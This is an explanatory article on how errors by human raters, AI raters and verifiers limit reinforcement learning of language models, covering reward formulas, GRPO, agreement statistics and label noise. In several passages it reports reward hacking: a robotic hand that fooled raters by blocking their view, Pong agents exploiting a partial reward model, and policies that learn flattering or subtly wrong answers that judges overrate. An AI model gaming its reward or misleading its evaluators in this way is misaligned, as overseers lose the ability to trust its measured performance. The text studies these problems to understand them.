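# How the quality of human and AI feedback limits reinforcement learning

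## What does reinforcement learning from feedback learn, and what can limit it?

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a language model on judgements of its own outputs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a person or a machine judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the better-judged ones more likely. In supervised learning, the other common training method, the model imitates texts that people have written. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The method's weakness is that the model learns to produce responses its judge rates highly, and every judge makes mistakes.

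In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) established the method in its current form. They asked people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour, and used the answers to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Their raters preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to that of the original model with 175 billion.

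### One round of training

Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", for example, a policy might give the correct answer, 408, a quarter of the time and a wrong number otherwise. The training program samples four responses, say 408, 398, 418 and 384, and a judge scores each. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly, making 408 a little more probable and the other three answers a little less. When the program returns to this prompt after training on others, it samples from the changed policy.

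*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a training run of 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, which makes about 5.3 million responses to judge over the whole run. The model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

People cannot read millions of responses, so human raters usually provide feedback indirectly, by supplying judgments that train a scoring model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, and each pair yields a preference label, a record of which response the rater thought was better. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second language model that can score any response, and used its scores during reinforcement learning.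 Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually refers to this method.

An AI rater is a language model that judges responses in place of a person, and training on its judgments is called RLAIF. For part of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses. The company ran each comparison four times, shuffling the order of the responses in case it affected the judgment, and averaged the results. It kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference in score and trained a reward model on them. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not simply learn to score longer ones higher.

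The remaining source of judgement is a verifier, a program or model that marks a response correct or incorrect, usually by checking it against a reference answer or a set of tests. For the multiplication, it compares the final number with 408, and for code, it runs the program on test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024), an account of how to train open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. DeepSeek used verifiers for its reasoning tasks because it had found reward models prone to reward hacking in large runs, where the policy raises its score without doing better work.

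### From preference labels to a policy

A preference label gives an order and no score. To get from one to the other, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the raters' labels as probable as possible.

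Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. Training on this label widens the gap between the two answers' rewards, but the label doesn't record whether the rater preferred that answer for the correct name, the caution or the greater length. The reward model has to infer the reason from other pairs and may get it wrong.

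The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another response's score. It also implies that raters are inconsistent when two responses are nearly tied but almost never when one is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random however large the difference in reward, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better response at 95%. In its basic form, the formula also assumes that all raters share the same underlying rewards. If half of them prefer brevity and half prefer detail, the fitted model looks the same as it would for a single undecided rater, even though no rater has made a mistake.

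With a reward model in hand, the training program looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. For a response that has become ten times more likely, this logarithm is log 10, or about 2.3. The constant τ sets how strongly drift is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues added this KL penalty to curb over-optimisation of the reward model, since a policy that drifts far enough can find responses that the reward model scores too highly.

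The ideal policy has an exact form, given by Liu and colleagues, in which the probability of a response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/τ). Suppose two responses start out equally likely and deserve the same reward, but the reward model scores the more flattering one a point too high. The ideal policy then gives the flattering response 2.7 times as often as the other at τ = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at τ = 0.1. The penalty limits the effect of this mistake, but it limits the effect of a deserved point of reward just as much.

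### The group-relative advantage

In RLVR many developers use an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps a KL penalty and scores each response against the other responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The four answers to 17 × 24 earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Dividing each answer's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the right answer and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. Software that divides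 the sum of squares by three instead of four gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

If all four answers had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the round. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt scales exactly with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would be all correct or all wrong. Some variants of the algorithm discard these groups or skip dividing by the standard deviation.

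### Kinds of error

The true reward of a response is the score that an error-free judge would give it. Training can use only the reward that the available judge gives, which can differ from the true reward in more than one way.

A rating error is random if, given the true quality of the response, it does not depend on anything else about the prompt or the response. For example, a tired teacher might tick the wrong box on one answer in twenty, regardless of who wrote it or how neatly. A systematic error depends on some feature such as length, format or dialect, as when a teacher gives every neatly written paper an extra mark. Raters can share systematic errors. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rating tasks whose constraints lead raters to prefer evasive answers. Hiring more raters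 for the same task would not average out that preference.

The direction of a verifier's error also matters. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a false positive as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts and a false negative as a right answer that it rejects. Either kind of error can be random or systematic. For example, a verifier that looks only for digits produces systematic false negatives because it rejects correct answers written in words, such as "four hundred and eight".

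The group-relative advantage shows what one wrong mark does to the four answers above, of which only 408 is right.

| Verifier's marks | 408 | 398 | 418 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| False negative on 408 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive on 398 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both errors | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the verifier rejects a right answer (a false negative), the model learns nothing from that round, but if it accepts a wrong one (a false positive), training reinforces that answer as strongly as it would a right one. If the errors are random, the next false positive may well reinforce a different wrong answer. The right answer, 408, is then still reinforced more on average, as long as the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. Statisticians call the difference between these two rates Youden's J.

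An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. Casper and colleagues describe a case from 2020 in which researchers used human judgements of flat images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object instead of towards the object, and the raters could not see the difference. Such an error may be rare in the starting model's responses and common a thousand training steps later, because each time it is rewarded, the policy becomes more likely to repeat it.

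### Three ways in which feedback limits training

Poor feedback can limit training by slowing learning. Christiano and colleagues measured this effect in Atari games, which keep score. They hid the score from their agents and trained some on labels from humans, who chose between short clips of play, and others on labels computed from the score. On most games, the agents with human labels did as well as or slightly worse than those with the same number of computed labels, and often about as well as those with 40% fewer computed labels. So human error mostly meant that agents needed more labels. But on Qbert, the agent with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to judge.

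Learning can also be slow when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can take arbitrarily long if such a model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. The paper's lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises the bound tenfold. The proofs assume exact gradients, which real training only estimates, but the paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the theory.

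A developer can make up for slow learning with more labels or more computing, but neither is safe when feedback changes which behaviour scores best. Further training then moves the policy further towards the wrong behaviour, and further labels from the same judge repeat the error. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, before the agents could play well. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Rater error did not cause this, because a program had computed the labels from the true score. The agents were optimising a reward model that had captured only part of the game. DeepSeek found a related problem with language models. Too many steps of training on preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it used them for only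 the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of *DeepSeek-R1*.

Poor feedback can also make it hard for developers to tell whether a model has improved. A chatbot has no objective score like Pong's, so developers often test it by asking raters again, who make the same mistakes as they did in training. Ouyang and colleagues used rater preference as their main measure. As a check, they brought in a second group of raters who had produced no training labels, and this group preferred the new model at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular people, but it does little to rule out a mistake common to both groups. The groups came from the same vendors, and the raters within each agreed on only about three in four comparisons, which is typical. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed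 more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Raters like these could prefer a model that had replaced its obvious errors with a larger number of subtle ones.

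## How reliable are human raters, and how is that measured?

Most preference labels can't be checked against a known correct answer, but researchers can measure how consistent they are. They can show the same pair of responses to several raters and count how often they make the same choice, or show it to one rater twice. Consistent raters can still be wrong, so estimating accuracy from consistency requires assumptions about how people make mistakes.

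### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It makes no allowance for luck: two people who toss a coin over every pair of responses will agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa makes that allowance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their usual rate of choosing each answer but ignored what they were rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more often than chance.

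Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs and each picks response A half the time. They would both pick A by chance on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each instead picks A 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

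This large drop makes sense if A means "safe" and B means "unsafe". Each rater marks 20 of the 100 responses as unsafe, but only 5 of those are the same. Two people who each picked 20 responses at random would have about 4 in common.

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Two raters who each judge 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones correctly, with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of items whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are unsafe but only 0.25 if 5% are, so a lower kappa on a second dataset does not show that its raters were worse. For preference pairs in random order, raters usually pick each position about half the time, so kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one.

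### Scales, larger groups and repeated judgements

Many studies ask how much better one response is, on a scale such as "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Ordinary kappa treats any two different answers as equally far apart. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, usually the square of the number of steps between the answers, and compares the average penalty with the average expected by chance:

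weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / chance penalty)

Ratings one step apart receive a penalty of 1, and ratings at opposite ends of the scale receive 16. But the penalty does not depend on whether the raters prefer different responses. If one rater chooses "A slightly better" and the other chooses "B slightly better", the penalty is 4. It is also 4 if they choose "A much better" and "about the same", although only the first disagreement reverses the preference label.

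Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), but works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Researchers can also choose how to measure the distance between two answers. Alpha calculates expected disagreement by pooling everyone's ratings. For the two raters who agree on 70 of 100 pairs and pick A half the time, alpha is also 0.40.

The choice of distance can change the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Diverging Preferences*, where three of them independently labelled the causes of 50 disagreements from each of two datasets, allowing several causes for each disagreement. On one dataset, kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as agreement, was 0.59, while alpha, with a distance that gave credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68. Alpha also reduces a whole group to one number, so it cannot show whether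 one careless rater or general uncertainty caused the disagreement.

Test-retest reliability compares a rater's judgements of the same item on two occasions. It can show whether raters disagree because they are individually inconsistent or because they want different things, which agreement between raters cannot show. If the second occasion comes too soon, the rater may remember the first answer. A rater can also consistently answer the wrong question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both could score perfectly on a retest even though they are judging different qualities.

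### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each pair has one right answer, and every rater finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 76%, and 73% implies about 84%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because two raters disagree whenever just one of them is wrong.

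These figures depend on every pair being equally hard, which is unrealistic. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show two pairs of summaries that 22 people compared. The vote was 22 to 0 on one pair and 11 to 11 on the other. They chose these as extremes, but raters who were 83% accurate on every pair would split evenly on only about three pairs in 10,000.

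If some pairs are harder to judge than others, average accuracy is lower than the formula implies. For example, raters who always get 46% of pairs right and guess at random on the other 54% would agree on 73% of pairs (46% + 27%) and also get 73% right. This is the lowest accuracy consistent with 73% agreement if raters are equally accurate, make independent errors and do no worse than chance on any pair. Under those conditions, their accuracy is between 73% and 84%.

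Accuracy can be even lower when raters make the same errors. Suppose that on a fifth of pairs, both raters wrongly prefer the same fluent but false answer. They then need to agree on only 66% of the remaining pairs to reach 73% agreement overall. That implies about 79% accuracy on the remaining pairs and 63% accuracy overall.

The formula also fails when raters differ in skill, since 73% agreement could come from one rater who is 96% accurate and another who is 75% accurate. The formula is meaningless when raters want different things.

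### How much raters agree in practice

The early papers on language models reported percent agreement. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, on labels from raters who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters in a second group agreed with one another about 77% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons of how helpful and harmless a chatbot was, and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were right about 63% of the time.

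Agreement differs between studies partly because it depends heavily on how far apart in quality the two responses are. Gooding and Mansoor cite figures from Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained a model to summarise online posts. Their researchers agreed on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from the same trained policy, but on about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. After discussing their choices, they agreed on about 95%. Many of the initial disagreements were therefore probably oversights, although discussion can also pressure people to conform.

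| Raters and task | Agreement | Accuracy, if errors are independent and raters equally skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers, chatbot responses | 63% | 63–76% |
| Researchers, two summaries from one policy | 65% | 65–77% |
| InstructGPT, raters who supplied training labels | 73% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, second group of raters | 77% | 77–87% |
| Researchers, model summary against a human one | 80% | 80–89% |

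A developer could raise agreement between raters by collecting only easy pairs, but a reward model might learn less from those labels. In a small experiment, Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons with different levels of agreement. The best model came from a set with mixed levels, rather than the set with the highest agreement, and the worst came from the set with the lowest.

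Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two newer datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between two scores served as the preference. Weighted kappa was 0.389 over about 12,000 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with the most disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues restored, so kappa calculated from the public version would be higher.

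HelpSteer2 has a higher kappa than MultiPref, but at least two raters strongly preferred opposite responses on 15% of its pairs, compared with 11% in MultiPref. Kappa averages over all pairs, so closer agreement on other pairs can raise it despite these conflicts. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements in both datasets to differences in taste or unclear prompts, and a minority to mistakes.

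How ties are counted can affect measured agreement as much as the raters do. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared trained in-house raters with a group from the general public on 209 pairs of responses to questions on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The groups gave the same verdict (better, same or worse) on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. When the researchers left out ties, agreement rose to 77% and opposite verdicts to 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% are presumably pairs that only one group called a tie. If so, the groups agreed on 92% of the pairs where both chose a side. The same 209 pairs therefore give an agreement rate of 70%, 77% or 92%, depending on how ties are counted. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by several percentage points.

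### Raters who disagree with themselves

If raters would change their own answers a week later, stable differences in what they want cannot explain all the disagreement between them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users like responses that draw on stored facts about them, provides the most direct test. Participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

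They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68%. Their choice matched the original in 34 of the 46 cases where the first preference was strong (74%) and 17 of the 29 where it was slight (59%). The scale allowed ties, so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to a tie. With only ten people, chance could easily explain the gap between strong and slight preferences. Even so, the researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because the slight ones seemed too unstable.

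In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked again months later. They had no stable opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many preference labels are also non-attitudes, and that developers should identify these before deciding how to combine the labels.

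Researchers compared the scores the same person gave on similar prompts in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses in their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

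Both rates probably overstate how unreliable the raters were. The rater had scored the same response twice in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases. In the others the responses differed, and the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. Four of the seven pairs of prompts in PluriHarms contain one prompt that the researchers consider more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored that prompt clearly higher, which the same paper later counts as correct. The rate also varies greatly with what counts as a repeat. Another analysis in the paper finds 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and classes 55% of them as inconsistent.

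The researchers then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no real preference but must give a score | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
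| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the response or the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue but has not made up their mind | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

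The types call for different remedies. A developer might discard non-attitudes, ask clearer questions where raters construct their preferences, and fix the task where they misread it. But the researchers sorted the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the response. They judged that no one could for greetings and thanks, so all 18 of those cases became non-attitudes almost by definition. A slip of the mouse would explain the scores for "Hello" equally well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, which makes carelessness less likely as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out in individual cases. They also acknowledge that the percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general, because they selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent.

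PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. For two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one rater gave scores of 100 and 0. The average score for the reactor requests also fell from 80 to 65 when the wording changed. Random errors would tend to cancel in an average over 91 people, so this looks like a systematic error if the requests really are equivalent. Three pairs are too few to show how often wording matters. A follow-up survey with only 15 participants found a significant effect for one of two pairs.

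In the paper's most consequential result, filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied almost as much within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, as among randomly chosen prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half.

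If this is right, inconsistent raters make the labels more permissive as well as noisier. But the result calls for caution. The researchers removed half of the raters, not just a few bad ones. For each prompt, they drew groups of five raters and compared the majority verdict in the full pool with the majority verdict in each half. The verdict changed on 17 prompts with the consistent half and on 11 with the inconsistent half. The paper does not give the total number of prompts, so readers cannot check the 18.6% figure. If that figure counts both sets of changes, the effect of filtering out the inconsistent raters is smaller than 18.6%. Similarly, the 13 points are the gap between the two halves, and removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

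The measure may also penalise careful raters. Some prompts about self-harm are far more dangerous than others, and a rater who distinguishes between them will give more varied scores within the topic than one who marks them all as harmful. Stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate either, since there are no known correct answers to check them against. The paper says it is an open question whether removing these raters improves reward models.

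Developers could learn more about raters' consistency at little cost by repeating items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. On a project of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, a 5% repeat rate would add $250. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to spot someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary raters, because a rater who is 80% consistent could easily score anywhere from 60% to 95% on 20 repeats.

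### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Agreement between two raters cannot reveal which of them is more accurate, but agreement among three can, if their errors are independent. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 77% of pairs, Ana and Cara on 63.5%, and Ben and Cara on 59%. For any two raters with accuracies q₁ and q₂,

2 × agreement − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1)

The left-hand side is 0.54 for Ana and Ben, 0.27 for Ana and Cara, and 0.18 for Ben and Cara. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2q − 1)² = 0.81 for Ana, so her accuracy is 95%. The same method gives 80% for Ben and 65% for Cara. The equations would also hold if Ana were right 5% of the time, Ben 20% and Cara 35%, so the method must assume that most raters do better than chance.

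Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a general version for doctors who had recorded different answers about the same patients. It works with any number of raters and labels, and proceeds in steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each possible answer, count how often each rater gives each label when that answer is provisionally correct. This yields a table of error rates for every rater.
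3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, so that accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

If Ana chooses one response and Ben and Cara choose the other, a majority vote goes against her. But with the accuracies above, and no reason to favour either response beforehand, Ana has a 72% chance of being right. The tables also separate different kinds of error. A rater who marks nearly everything as safe will have a low error rate on safe responses and a high one on unsafe responses, so the method gives little weight to their "safe" ratings.

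The method inherits the assumptions behind the accuracy formula. In its basic form, it treats all items with the same correct answer as equally hard. If Ben and Cara both prefer longer responses regardless of quality, they will agree often, and the method may rate them as accurate and Ana as inaccurate. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which Ghafouri and colleagues dispute. When a rater with a minority taste keeps disagreeing with the rest, the method will count that taste as error.

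### How many raters does an item need?

If raters' errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, majority votes quickly become more accurate as raters are added. Raters who are each 84% accurate reach 93% as a group of three and 97% as a group of five. Extra votes add nothing on pairs where each rater is guessing at random. Real gains seem to be smaller than this calculation suggests. In the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77%.

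*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used simulations based on real ratings to study how many ratings an evaluation needs to tell two models apart. The researchers resampled items and raters from existing datasets to create a reference set of human ratings and the outputs of two simulated models. One model matched the human ratings as closely as another sample of raters would, while the other had 30% of its ratings replaced at random. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings with which a statistical test could detect the difference.

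The answer depends on whether the developer wants to compare only the most common label for each item or the whole spread of its ratings, such as 60% "safe" and 40% "unsafe".

| Dataset | Ratings needed using the most common label | Ratings needed using the spread |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, safety of chatbot conversations | 5,000 (40 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
| D3code, offensive language | 10,000 (100 per item) | 1,000 (100 per item) |
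| Toxicity, social media comments | 2,500 (1 per item) | 1,000 (20 per item) |

The numbers in brackets are the raters per item that gave the clearest result for that total. The three to five raters per item usual in evaluations would be far too few on DICES and D3code. Comparing the spread of ratings takes fewer ratings in total but more for each item, because a handful of raters cannot show whether opinion is split 60–40 or 80–20. Detecting smaller differences between models takes much more data. When Pandita and colleagues replaced only 20% of the second model's ratings, 50,000 ratings were not enough on DICES when comparing the most common label, while comparing the spread took 2,500.

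The simulations also show why it matters who gave each rating. A strict rater raises the harm score of every item they see, so their ratings are not independent evidence. On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and the most common label, a test that accounted for this gave a p-value of 0.045. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) A test that ignored it gave 0.019, which overstates the evidence. Many public datasets do not record which rater gave which rating, so their users cannot correct for this or apply the Dawid–Skene method.

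The low requirement for Toxicity may be misleading. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters and reran the simulation, the results resembled those for Toxicity. With only a few real raters to resample, the simulation may miss much of the variation between people and so underestimate how many raters an evaluation needs.

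## What does random error in preference labels do to training?

If raters sometimes pick the wrong response at random, the better response still wins most comparisons, but by a smaller margin. Suppose raters reverse their true preference on a fraction e of comparisons, whatever the comparison is about. If an error-free rater would prefer response A with probability P, the labels favour A with probability

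(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

Here (1 − e)P is the share of labels that correctly favor A, and e(1 − P) is the share that favor A by mistake. With e = 0.2, a true preference of 90% for A appears as 74% in the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, log(P / (1 − P)), so the label errors reduce it from 2.20 to 1.05.

| True preference | True reward gap | Preference in the labels | Reward gap in the labels |
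|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The responses keep their order as long as e is below 0.5, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. At e = 0.2, no gap can exceed 1.39 in the fitted rewards, the log-odds of 80%, so a disastrous response scores only a little below a mediocre one. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and error-free raters would prefer one of them 99% of the time. With true rewards and τ = 1, the ideal policy gives the worse response once for every 99 times it gives the better one. With rewards fitted to the noisy labels, it gives the worse response about once for every four. Lowering τ would correct the shrinkage only if every gap had shrunk by the same factor.

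### The cost in labels

If a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, the better response's lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so a flip rate of 20% shrinks the lead to 0.6 times its size. The sampling error in a percentage falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor, 1/(1 − 2e)², for a training method that corrects for flips. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. The proof assumes that the developer knows e and that the policy has a simple mathematical form. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, human labels were often worth about 40% less than computed ones, which by this formula corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%.

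More labels may not recover the right behaviour if e varies with the content of the responses. Suppose raters make mistakes on 5% of comparisons that depend on politeness but on 40% of those that depend on facts, which take longer to check. If the true preference is 90% in both cases, it appears in the labels as 86% for politeness and 58% for facts, which correspond to reward gaps of 1.82 and 0.32. As Liu and colleagues explain, a simple reward model is a logistic regression, which adds up the value of each feature of a response. Such a model would score a polite but wrong answer 1.5 points above a curt but correct one, although error-free raters would be evenly split. Extra labels would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. The gap arises even though the raters are right more often than not on both kinds of comparison. If e rises above 0.5 for some kind of comparison, the preference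 reverses. For example, at e = 0.6, a true preference of 90% appears as 42%.

### Majority votes

Developers can lower e by asking several raters about each pair and keeping the majority's choice. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, at least three of them are right with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four raters are right. The vote cuts the flip rate from 30% to 16%. At 30%, training needs 6.25 times as many pairs as it would with clean labels. At 16%, it needs only 2.2 times as many pairs, but each pair needs five labels, so the total number of labels is 11 times as high. By this formula, a developer with plenty of pairs does better to label each one once. Voting makes more sense for test sets, or when suitable pairs are scarce.

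Voting helps less if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater is right on 70% of pairs overall, but a fifth of the pairs mislead every rater. Each rater is then right on 87.5% of the other pairs. A majority vote of five raters gets 98% of those pairs right and none of the misleading ones, or 79% overall, and adding more raters can't raise this above 80%. If 30% of pairs mislead everyone and nobody makes a mistake on the rest, five raters are exactly as accurate as one.

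### Noisy test labels

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-out pairs on which it prefers the response that a rater chose. Mistakes in those labels lower the score. If the reward model is right with probability a, the test label is right with probability t, and their mistakes are independent, they match with probability

a × t + (1 − a)(1 − t)

If preference labels are right 75% of the time, with errors at random, a perfect reward model agrees with 75% of them. A model that is 90% accurate agrees with 70% (67.5% where both are right plus 2.5% where both are wrong), and a coin toss agrees with 50%. The difference in measured accuracy between guessing and a perfect model is therefore only 25 percentage points.

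A developer who knows t, the share of labels that are correct, can calculate a reward model's true accuracy from its score, but the result is sensitive to t. A score of 70% implies an accuracy of 95% if t is 72%, 90% if t is 75%, and 83% if t is 80%. If t is 75%, a model can score above 75% only by luck or by reproducing some of the raters' mistakes. When two models score close to 75%, the one with the higher score may therefore be less accurate.

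### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

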